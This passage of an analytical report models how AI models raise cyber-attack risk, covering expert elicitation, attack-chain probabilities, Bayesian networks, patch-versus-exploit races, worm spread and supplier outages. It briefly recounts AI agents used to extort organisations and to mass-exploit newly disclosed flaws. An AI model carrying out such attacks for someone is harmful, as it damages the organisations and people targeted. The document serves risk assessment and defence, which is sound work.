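The third step is to estimate the baseline. Murray and colleagues used police, government and industry data, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. Data on success rates are especially poor because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims report only the attacks they notice. If an analyst knows of 50 successful attacks but not whether there were 500 attempts or 50,000, the success rate could be 10% or 0.1%.

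Next, the researchers choose key risk indicators, the measurements they will use to infer AI's effect. They considered more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because another AI model graded the answers. They use Cybench and BountyBench even for attack steps that neither tests well, such as deceiving people.

In the fifth step, experts estimate each risk factor, assuming that attackers have an AI model that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. For example, an expert might put the chance of getting into a small company at 30% if the model can solve the easiest BountyBench task and 50% if it can solve the hardest. These estimates form a table that converts any score into a value for each risk factor.

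The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw picks one expert at random and samples every factor from that expert's ranges. This preserves the expert's general optimism or pessimism, which would partly cancel out if each factor came from a different expert.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) says the method should support statements such as "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". The cyber study mainly reports expected damage, though it acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer an exceedance probability of this kind. It recommends modelling extreme losses separately because experts find them hard to judge intuitively.

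### How errors multiply along a chain of steps

If an attack needs n steps, its chance of success is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones. A ten-step attack has an 11% chance of success if each p is 80%, and a 35% chance if each is 90%. An expert who estimates 90% for every step when the true figure is 80% therefore overestimates the attack's chance of success by a factor of more than three.

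The error is smaller if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the true figure for each step is equally likely to be 80% or 90%, independently of the others. The success rate for the whole attack then has a 98% chance of being between 14% and 28%. But an expert who overestimates a model's skill at one step will probably overestimate it at others, so the range is again 11% to 35%.

The calculation also depends on whether attackers can try again and whether the steps are linked. In each row of the table, an attacker facing a randomly chosen network has an 80% chance of succeeding in a single try at any one step.

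| How the ten steps work | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One try at each step, all independent | 11% |
| Up to two tries at each step | 66% |
| Up to three tries at each step | 92% |
| Unlimited tries, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack | 31% |
| One try at each step; half of networks are weak (100% per step) and half strong (60% per step) | 50% |

With unlimited tries and nobody watching, the attacker in this example would eventually succeed. If defenders notice half of the failed tries and stop the attack when they do, the chance of success falls to 31%, even though the attacker is just as skilled. On AISI's earlier ranges, a model could set off security alerts without penalty, so a high score may partly reflect unlimited retries. The most useful extra measurement would be how often a failed try gives the attacker away.

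The last row shows what happens when success at one step makes success at the next more likely. An attacker who completes the first step is probably in a weak network, so the chance of success at the second step is 85% rather than 80%, and by the tenth it is over 99%. Murray and colleagues try to account for this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step, given success at the one before. An expert who ignored that condition and answered 80% every time would underestimate the attack's chance of success by a factor of nearly five.

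Their model does not explicitly represent retries, alternative routes or partial success. When an attacker uses a tactic several times, the expert has to give one probability that covers all those uses. The expert therefore has fewer questions to answer, but each one is harder.

### What the experts and simulated experts estimated

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, learn what the others think, and then estimate again. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop led by skilled forecasters before the second round.

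Each expert had to make about 50 estimates to cover ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Repeating this for nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. The results for every scenario except ransomware are based on these simulated experts, though one human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

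The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most for future risk.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack were each 70% lower, expected damage would be 97% lower, because these quantities are multiplied together. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did. Nobody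 knows which group was closer to the truth, because the actual increase hasn't been measured.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI models of 2025 than in the baseline. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest influence. The chance of success also rose in seven scenarios, though not the same seven.

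The two exceptions, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by leading states, are probably not evidence that AI reduces risk, although the simulated experts did argue that unreliable AI tools could hinder a skilled attacker. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. For quantities, the study calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage has a lowest value of $1 million, a best guess of $2 million and a highest value of $30 million. The mean is $6.5 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $2.5 million but lowers the highest value to $5 million, the mean falls to $2.7 million.

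Given these problems, the advice not to base decisions on the exact numbers is sound. The comparison between scenarios is also less reliable than it looks, because one AI model produced the estimates for eight of them and may have made the same mistakes in all eight.

### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose combining benchmark scores with incident reports, expert opinion and other data in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node with arrows to the nodes it influences. Every node has several possible states, and their probabilities depend on the states of the nodes that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, the calculation updates the rest. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, with a benchmark score as the starting node.

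Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. The nodes in their model include how convincing the message is, how skilled the attacker is and how often defences detect the message. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written. Messages by human experts did about as well, while only 12% of recipients clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages.

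These rates can go into a small invented network. Suppose 40% of phishing messages come from such an AI system, the rest are ordinary, and filters let through 20% of each kind. The chance that a message leads to a click is 0.2 × (0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 12%), or about 5.8%. If the AI share rises to 80%, the chance becomes 9.1%. The network can also be used to infer the cause of a click. With the original 40% share, a message that led to a click had a 75% chance of coming from the AI system.

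The measured uplift from AI depends on the attacker's skill. Someone who could write only ordinary phishing messages would get 4.5 times as many clicks with the system, while an expert would mostly save time. A network therefore needs a node for the attacker's skill rather than a single average uplift.

Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of observations. For example, an expert's estimate of a 30% success rate, given the weight of 10 trials, counts as three successes in 10 trials. If researchers then observe 12 successes in 20 real trials, the combined estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The original opinion matters less as data accumulate. Without data, however, the estimate is still just the expert's opinion, even if the network is elaborate.

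Phishing illustrates the method well because it is common, but it is far from a large cyberattack. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related scams in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. Even if AI multiplied those losses by ten, they would be under a tenth of the $10 billion threshold. Phishing matters for a large attack mainly as a first step, so the estimate would still need probabilities for all the later steps.

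The network also needs testing. Jackson and colleagues list several possible checks, including whether its structure matches known attacks, whether experts find it plausible and whether it agrees with other measures of risk. The hardest check to pass is whether the network, given only earlier data, would have predicted incidents such as the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign. A network could fail this check even if the experts who helped build it find it plausible.

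### When models outgrow the benchmark

Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that AI models can reliably solve all its tasks, the table that Murray and colleagues built from expert estimates gives the same risk for every later model. Two models could both have perfect scores on Cybench and BountyBench even if one always failed at Zero Energy and the other always succeeded. Critics can reasonably object that a table built around one benchmark loses its value within a few years, or even months.

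Defenders of the method have a partial answer. The scenarios, the four factors and the baseline do not depend on the benchmark, so researchers would have to repeat only the last three of the six steps. The old table would also still contain a testable prediction, the estimated risk when attackers have an AI model that can solve every task. Once such models are widely available to attackers, researchers can compare that estimate with what happens.

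But repeating even those steps is slow. The Delphi study alone took weeks or months of experts' time, and harder tests may not stay difficult for long. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A new table could be out of date before the experts finished their second round.

Researchers could link an old test to a new one by giving both to the same models, much as exam boards compare exams from different years. That works only if some models get intermediate scores on both tests. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two Astra models succeeded every time, so the results don't show how large the difference between them is. Ranges that award points for partial progress would be more useful here.

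A scale with no upper limit would avoid saturation. One such scale is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 AISI found that this length was doubling within months for cyber tasks. But AISI also said the trend did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An open-ended scale would keep the risk model's input up to date, but experts would still have to guess what each value means for real attacks.

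The objection therefore undermines the specific numbers more than the method. Risk modelers should build their models so that the benchmark can be replaced, and state the range of benchmark scores for which their estimates hold.

### Studies that would supply the chance of success

The most direct evidence would come from controlled trials in which researchers randomly assign people to attack a test network with or without AI, then compare how many succeed. A trial should include people at several skill levels, since AI may help beginners and experts at different steps. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker.

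Such trials need many participants. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use fewer if they also measured how many steps each person completes and how long each step takes. Murray and colleagues point out that some trials are practically impossible, such as one with a leading state's hackers, and that no trial can test AI models that don't exist yet. But trials could still replace the experts' guesses for hobbyists and individual professionals, the groups in which AI may create the most new attackers.

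Researchers also need tests against people defending the network. In April 2026 AISI said it planned ranges with active defenders. It has since said that the next version of Zero Energy will test models from two starting positions, outside and inside the network. Companies that already hire specialists to attack their systems could let AI agents try the same exercise on an isolated copy. If the defenders did not know when an attack would come, the results would show how often they noticed it and how quickly they responded. One run at each of twenty companies would give a better estimate of the average chance of success than twenty runs at one company.

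Finally, researchers should check laboratory scores against observed misuse. Before a developer releases an AI model, evaluators could publish a prediction of which attack steps it will make easier, and by how much. Incident investigators could then look for the change. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but there is no rise in real-world figures, that is a reason to review the risk model. The check works better for single steps than for total damage, which also depends on the number of attackers and on luck.

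Some evidence for estimating an attack's chance of success already exists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that draws on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues identify the steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Jackson and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. Cases like this show that AI can help an unskilled attacker complete a whole operation, but they do not give a success rate because nobody knows how many similar attackers tried and failed.

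Decoy networks could help supply the missing data on failed attacks. Researchers could set up realistic but isolated systems, record every intrusion attempt, and note how far each one got and whether it showed signs of AI use. Skilled attackers might recognise and avoid the decoys, so the results would mainly describe less careful attackers. But they would still give an observed success rate for each step, which researchers could compare with the rate implied by a benchmark score.

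## How much AI helps defenders

An AI model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the company that makes the software. Defence is therefore the only term in the basic equation that could make AI's marginal risk negative, which would mean that AI prevents more damage than it enables. So far AI has made finding flaws much faster, but there is little sign that organisations install the fixes any faster. So AI will probably raise the risk at first, and researchers disagree about what happens later.

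### The race between patch and exploit

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw. Defenders then have to write a fix, release it as a patch and get users to install it, while attackers have to write an exploit and launch the attack. A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Halstead and Righetti describe a test in which Mythos Preview produced a basic exploit within 31 minutes of a patch's release.

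Installing patches is usually the slowest step for defenders. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) estimates that 78% of patches exist before the flaw becomes public, but half of systems take about 100 days to install a typical patch. It concludes that installing patches faster could matter more than writing either patches or exploits faster.

AI can already write many patches. In tests for a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Installing patches is harder to automate. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that updates can interrupt work and that a faulty one can cause a widespread outage. He expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing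 them.

Attackers appear to be getting faster, while defenders are not. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attackers now start using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch comes out. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Most of that fall came before the strongest AI models existed, so AI can't be the main cause. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reports that, according to Verizon, the median time to install a patch has risen from 32 days. Verizon also found that 31% of data breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw.

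The average of minus seven days covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few flaws exploited in secret for months could lower it a lot. Attackers never use most flaws. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* counts 146 serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but only 0.8% of those disclosed. Rapid7 sells security products, and its count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

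AI has already left defenders less time to patch in at least one real campaign. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. The attacker broke into the first real system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

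### How much exposure a faster exploit adds

The harm a flaw can do depends on how many machines are still unpatched once an exploit exists and how long they stay unpatched. Multiplying the two gives a total in machine-days.

Suppose a million machines run a program with a serious flaw, and the unpatched share halves every 100 days, as in Lohn and Jackson's data. If attackers have an exploit 30 days after the patch comes out, 81% of the machines are still vulnerable. Each stays unpatched for another 144 days on average, for a total of about 117 million machine-days of exposure. The table compares this with faster exploits and faster installation. The right-hand column assumes that the unpatched share halves every 10 days, so 90% of machines have the patch after about a month. That is close to Microsoft's figures for Windows, which Halstead and Righetti cite.

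| When the exploit is ready | Exposure if half of machines install in 100 days | Exposure if half install in 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 117 million machine-days | 1.8 million |
| 1 day after the patch | 143 million | 13 million |
| 7 days before the patch | 151 million | 21 million |

A much faster exploit multiplies the exposure of fast installers by twelve, but adds less than 30% to that of slow installers, because most of their machines would have been open anyway. Fast installers are still far safer than slow ones, but they lose most of the protection their speed used to give them.

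Machine-days are a better guide to slow campaigns than to fast ones. When a worm spreads in hours, as WannaCry did, its reach depends mainly on how many machines are vulnerable at launch.

### Why risk can rise first and fall later

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) defines the dangerous period as the time needed to fix a flaw minus the time attackers need to build a reliable exploit. If a fix takes 60 days and an exploit takes 40, the period lasts 20 days. It shrinks to 10 days if AI makes both sides twice as fast, but grows to 26 days if AI makes attackers ten times as fast and defenders only twice as fast.

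Faghani also models what happens when people find flaws faster than they can fix them. The unfixed flaws pile up, and staff have more trouble picking out the dangerous ones. He distinguishes between a temporary surge, as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over many years, and the steady flow of flaws in new code.

An invented example shows how the surge can raise risk before it lowers it. A large body of software has 1,000 hidden flaws, and programmers add five more each week. Each week, attackers and defenders find the same 0.5% of the hidden flaws at the same time. Fixing a flaw on every machine takes ten weeks on average. Then both sides get the same AI model, which lets them find flaws ten times as fast but cuts the average time to fix one only to eight weeks.

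| Time since both sides got AI | Hidden flaws | Known flaws not yet fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1,000 | 50 |
| 12 weeks | 590 | 240 |
| 1 year | 170 | 84 |
| 2 years | 105 | 43 |
| 5 years | 100 | 40 |

The number of flaws that attackers can use, shown in the right-hand column, rises almost fivefold in three months and takes about 19 months to fall below its old level. Even if defenders had the model to themselves for the first four months, about 225 known flaws would still be open when attackers got it, although attackers would have to find those flaws themselves.

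Risk can rise even if AI speeds up every step of defence as much as it speeds up attackers. In Cosandal and colleagues' model, each attacker who exploits a flaw attracts others, and defenders must find the flaw and then patch it before many more join. With the model's starting values, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. When both sides become twice as fast, the number of attackers grows faster than defenders can find flaws. The average then becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open long enough to attract enormous numbers of attackers.

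The result depends on the size of the speed-up. With other values in the same formula, the average falls from 34 to 18 if both sides become 20% faster, and is back at 34 if they become 50% faster. No real crowd of attackers grows without limit, and the average stays finite in a second version of the model in which attackers lose interest over time. So the model is better evidence that equal help can hurt defenders than of how much it would hurt them. In the model, finding flaws also becomes the bottleneck after the twofold speed-up, whereas in practice the bottleneck in 2026 has been fixing them.

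### Which side gains in the long run

Halstead and Righetti define the offence–defence balance as the defender's spending divided by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given chance of success. A technology that raises this ratio favours attack, but it need not lead to more attacks. For example, if AI made worms cheaper only for states that did not want to release them, while also helping companies fix their software, the risk from worms would fall.

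Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment on both sides may favour attack at first and defence later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. If each finds 10%, the attacker has on average 9 flaws that the defender has missed. This rises to 25 when each finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the attacker has fewer at every stage. Halstead and Righetti think AI could increase this overlap, because many people would use similar tools, or reduce it, because they would use different models and instructions.

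The argument works only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws. Lohn and Jackson's data cast some doubt on this. Simple automated tools stop finding new flaws within months, but people in a programme that pays them for finding flaws keep discovering more. If the trend continued, they would still find about one every two weeks after ten years. A more creative AI model might therefore keep finding new flaws for both sides, and Lohn and Jackson warn that this could help attackers more. Programmers also add flaws as they write new code, increasingly with AI. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a warning that more than 10% of AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities.

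One clear advantage for defenders is that they can search their software for flaws before anyone else has it. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk of worms to rise over the first two weeks to three months after a new AI capability appears. They think defenders' searches could start to lower it after 6 to 12 months, as tested software replaces older versions, but they call the longer-term effect ambiguous.

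Lohn doubts that a single answer applies to all of cybersecurity. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and found that AI would strengthen some on each side and weaken others. For example, AI could make small organisations that can't afford security staff harder to attack, but it could also reveal hardware flaws that are difficult to patch. Defenders can also switch off a service they can't protect, which prevents an attack but leaves users without the service.

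Others expect a lasting gain for defenders. Anthropic, which sells AI tools for this work, predicts that AI will eventually make important software much more secure, after a risky period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is also optimistic, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. CSIS thinks the gain depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI defences, and notes that the strongest results still come from pilots and controlled tests.

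Browsers and operating systems may well gain in the long run, because their makers have skilled staff and can update most machines automatically. Hospitals and water companies that run old, rarely updated software are less likely to benefit. Even prompt patching may not protect them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and Chinese state hackers began using a similar, unpatched flaw within days. An estimate for a $10 billion attack must give these slower organisations heavy weight, because an attack can become very large by reaching many of them at once.

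Patching is also only part of defence. Lohn and Jackson model phishing campaigns in which a single report lets defenders block every message. The best-planned campaign has a 28% chance of getting into an organisation undetected. If AI writes messages as persuasive as those of skilled human attackers, the chance rises to 84%. If automatic filters can also recognise 25% of the messages, it falls back to 28%. These results depend on assumed inputs, but they show how better detection could cancel out a large gain for attackers.

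### What early access for defenders has achieved

The best evidence from 2026 comes from Project Glasswing. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. By late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

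Progress was much slower for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 possible flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

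In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier finds it strange that so few flaws had been fixed and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. He also disputes that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's explanation is that many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, that some patches appear without an announcement, and that maintainers are overloaded. It also says publishing the details too early would help attackers.

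Anthropic reports that a fix takes two weeks on average, which is hard to reconcile with so few patches. The average may cover only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, which would leave out the slowest cases. Companies that fix their own code seem to be faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

None of these figures measures how many attacks early access prevented. In Rapid7's data, attackers exploited 0.8% of flaws. If the same share applied to these 10,000 flaws, fixing them all would have kept attackers from exploiting about 80. The true number could be higher, because the partners make some of the world's most important software and AI makes more flaws worth exploiting. Anthropic counts patches once developers have written them, but a patch protects only the users who install it.

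### What happens when a model leaves defence out

Halstead and Righetti's risk model multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage they would cause. It has no separate term for better defence, which isn't one of Murray and colleagues' four factors either. The people who supplied estimates may have allowed for it in their answers, but nobody can tell by how much. Halstead and Righetti explain that there is little good data on the things that determine the balance between attack and defence, and that these affect one another in complicated ways. They also think AI developers should mainly consider the first 6 to 12 months after a release, when there has been little time to replace old software.

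Leaving out AI's effect on defence probably makes the risk look too high over five years, but it can make the risk look too low over one year, because a surge of newly found flaws gives attackers more to use before defenders have fixed them. In the example with 1,000 hidden flaws, the number of known, unfixed flaws averages about 163 in the first year. An analyst who assumed that AI made no difference to defence would use the old figure of 50, less than a third of that. By the fifth year the number is 40, so the old figure would be 25% too high.

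An analyst who measured the effect in the first year and applied that average to all five years would overestimate the five-year average of 68 open flaws by a factor of 2.4. The error in the final probability could be larger or smaller, because the chance of a large attack is not proportional to the number of open flaws. One-year and five-year estimates therefore need separate values for how much AI helps defenders.

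### Measuring the effect of defence

The most useful measurement would be how quickly organisations in each sector install patches. Halstead and Righetti cite a study in which the time for half of users to install a patch ranged from 15 to 268 days, depending on the software, but the data are more than ten years old. Software makers can often see which versions their customers run, so they could publish how long it takes for 50%, 90% and 99% of machines in each sector, such as hospitals, banks or utilities, to receive an important patch. The last few per cent matter because they can still be a very large number of machines.

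Researchers also need to know what share of the flaws found by AI are fixed before anyone uses them in an attack. They could record when AI found each flaw, when the maker released a patch, when most users had installed it and when the first attack occurred. Flaws that haven't been fixed yet must stay in the data, or the average time to fix a flaw will look too short. The sample also has to be large. If attackers use 0.8% of flaws, a sample of 530 would include only about four that they used, and a sample of 10,000 about 80. Researchers could also give the same software to two different AI models and measure how much their findings overlap, to estimate how many flaws attackers are likely to find that defenders have missed.

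Estimates for longer periods depend on how quickly organisations replace old software. If they replace 10% of it each year, 90% remains after one year and 59% after five. If they replace 20%, the figures are 80% and 33%. The difference hardly affects an estimate for next year, but over five years it almost halves the amount of old software that attackers can still exploit.

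## From a successful intrusion to damage on a large scale

Most attackers who get into a network do limited damage. Halstead and Righetti report that, apart from the major worms, the costliest attacks in a 2020 review by the US cybersecurity agency CISA were the hacks of a government personnel office ($760 million) and the health insurer Anthem ($376 million). An intrusion usually reaches one organisation, which can disconnect its machines, restore its data from backups and resume work. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) argues that this is why damage from cyberattacks is often reversible.

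However, recovery can depend on luck. NotPetya nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

Damage becomes large when one attack stops many organisations at once and they recover slowly. At NotPetya's estimated cost of $17,000 per infected machine, an attack would have to infect about 590,000 machines to cause $10 billion in damage. An attacker can do harm on that scale by releasing software that spreads by itself, compromising a supplier that many organisations share, or disrupting infrastructure such as the power grid.

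### How a worm spreads

Researchers model worms in much the same way as infectious diseases. In 2002, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived a mathematical model from data on Code Red, a worm that spread in July 2001. The standard epidemic model today sorts machines into those that are vulnerable, those that are infected, and those that can no longer catch or spread the worm. Its central formula is:

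change in infected machines per hour = β × I × S/N − γ × I

Here, I is the number of infected machines, S the number still vulnerable, and N the total. Each infected machine tries to infect β others per hour, and a share S/N of those attempts finds a vulnerable one. People clean or disconnect a share γ of the infected machines each hour, which the last term subtracts. Infections grow exponentially at first, then slow down as more attempts hit machines that already have the worm.

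An outbreak grows only if each infected machine infects more than one other before it goes offline. The table shows a hypothetical worm spreading among a billion machines. Each infected machine attempts one infection an hour.

| Vulnerable at the start | Average time until an infected machine goes offline | Machines each one infects at the start | Total infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 hours | 2 | 159 million |
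| 15% | 10 hours | 1.5 | 87 million |
| 12% | 10 hours | 1.2 | 38 million |
| 20% | 6 hours | 1.2 | 63 million |
| 20% | 4.5 hours | 0.9 | Very few |

Reducing the share of machines that are vulnerable from 20% to 12% prevents three-quarters of the infections. Disconnecting machines after 6 hours instead of 10 prevents 60%, and disconnecting them after 4.5 hours stops the outbreak.

The total is this sensitive only when the worm spreads barely fast enough to keep going. WannaCry spread much faster than that, with the number of infections doubling about every 1.2 hours. If few machines went offline in those first hours, defenders would have had to disconnect the average infected machine within about 1.7 hours to stop the growth, which few organisations could do by hand. A worm that fast would reach nearly every vulnerable machine, so patching half of them beforehand would roughly halve the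 total.

The model also treats every machine as equally able to reach every other, but firewalls divide real networks into parts. A worm may therefore infect nearly all the machines in one company and none in another.

### Worse versions of WannaCry and NotPetya

Several things limited the damage from the WannaCry and NotPetya worms in 2017. WannaCry contained a kill switch that a researcher activated after seven hours, and Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. Both worms exploited a flaw that had had a patch available for a month or two. Halstead and Righetti estimate that without such limits, the worst versions of these worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

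In one calculation, Halstead and Righetti assume that WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours, that nobody had installed the patch, which leaves about 400 million vulnerable machines, and that damage rises in proportion to infections. Starting from $2 billion, the damage reaches $66 billion after six more hours, $210 billion after eight and $3.9 trillion after 13, when there are no vulnerable machines left to infect. The result depends almost entirely on when the doubling stops. They call this model unreliable, and think the spread would have slowed substantially once the worm had infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines.

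Halstead and Righetti also extrapolate Ukraine's losses from NotPetya to the whole world. If every country had lost 0.5% of its GDP, as Ukraine's finance minister said his country did, the total would be $408 billion. A Ukrainian official claimed that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share of the world's two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion, though they give $25 billion, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The $50 billion leaves out all lost business, and both claims about Ukraine are hard to verify.

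Finally, Halstead and Righetti use three scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019, in which a worm spreads by email, encrypts roughly 30–73 million computers and costs $85–193 billion. The cost per computer is about $2,600–2,800, less than a sixth of Halstead and Righetti's estimate for NotPetya. Lloyd's also assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40% of a company's computers. But in 2017, NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica.

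Halstead and Righetti give two reasons to doubt the highest figures. Defenders would have had time to disconnect and patch machines as the worm spread. Also, a company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. These are good reasons to reject an estimate in the trillions, but they don't support any particular number. The figure of $100 billion is a judgement that relies heavily on the Lloyd's scenarios, and Halstead and Righetti could not tell what Lloyd's based its estimates of lost business on.

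Security has also improved since 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect when a machine suddenly starts contacting many others. Halstead and Righetti therefore take $150 billion as a rough upper limit for the damage from a worm today, and $10 billion as the lower limit. Every worm in that range would count as a large attack, although WannaCry probably did not. AI could raise the damage by helping attackers avoid coding errors, or by giving powerful exploits to people who want to cause as much destruction as possible.

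Such estimates are older than either worm. In June 2004, Dawn reported that Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had modelled a "worst-case" attack on the United States. They assumed that state-sponsored attackers would use an unpublished flaw in common Windows services and a highly destructive worm, and estimated direct damage of $50 billion or more. *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (Donelan, 2004) gives their range as $52–103 billion, or roughly $90–180 billion in 2026 dollars. Donelan objected that some people rebuild their Windows computers every year anyway, so part of the cost of rebuilding after an attack would not be an extra loss.

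The 2004 range is close to the Lloyd's range, but this is weak evidence that either is right. Both estimate the cost of a very successful worm, but there is no real worm that caused nearly that much damage to check them against.

### When many organisations share a supplier

A worm has to infect its victims one by one, while an attack on a shared supplier can stop all of its customers at once. The damage then depends mainly on how long the supplier is down and how well the customers can manage without it. Suppose 100,000 firms each lose $20,000 for every day that a supplier is down. Together they lose $2 billion a day, or $10 billion in five days. If half of them find another way to work after the first day, the losses take nine days to reach $10 billion.

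Most real outages have been much shorter. The failure of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 lasted 15 hours. CyberCube's range for the insured loss, combined with the Lloyd's estimate that insurance covers 7–13% of the damage from a major cloud outage, implies total damage of between $0.3 billion and $8.3 billion. The total could have been higher, because policies with waiting periods cover a smaller share of the damage from a short outage. An attacker could plausibly cause more than $10 billion in damage by keeping a service like this down for several days, but would have to defeat the provider's efforts to restore it throughout.

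Losses also spread to firms that have no direct link to the supplier, but estimates of this effect vary greatly. In the NotPetya study by Crosignani and colleagues, customers lost about $4 in revenue for every $1 that the infected firms reported losing. For its 2019 scenarios, Lloyd's used a table of trade between industries and added only about 44 cents of indirect loss per dollar of direct loss. With the NotPetya ratio, the mildest Lloyd's scenario would cost about $300 billion instead of $85 billion.

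The NotPetya ratio may be too high for a global attack, because such an attack would infect many of the customers directly and leave fewer indirect losses to add. But customers would find it harder to switch suppliers if other suppliers were down too, which would raise indirect losses.

Banks are a special case because they depend on one another for payments and on the public's confidence. If one large bank can't send payments, others may run short of cash, and worried customers may withdraw money from banks that are working normally. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the International Monetary Fund, which found that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017 and warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability.

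In 2023, Lloyd's published a scenario in which a cyberattack on the financial system causes $3.5 trillion in losses. Johansmeyer objects that no cyber incident has ever cost more than $40 billion, before adjusting for inflation. His comparison is a good reason not to treat the scenario as typical, but it can't rule the scenario out, because banking crises are rare and no cyberattack has yet started one. There is no estimate of how often an outage at a bank or a payment system would turn into a crisis.

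### Attacks on the power grid

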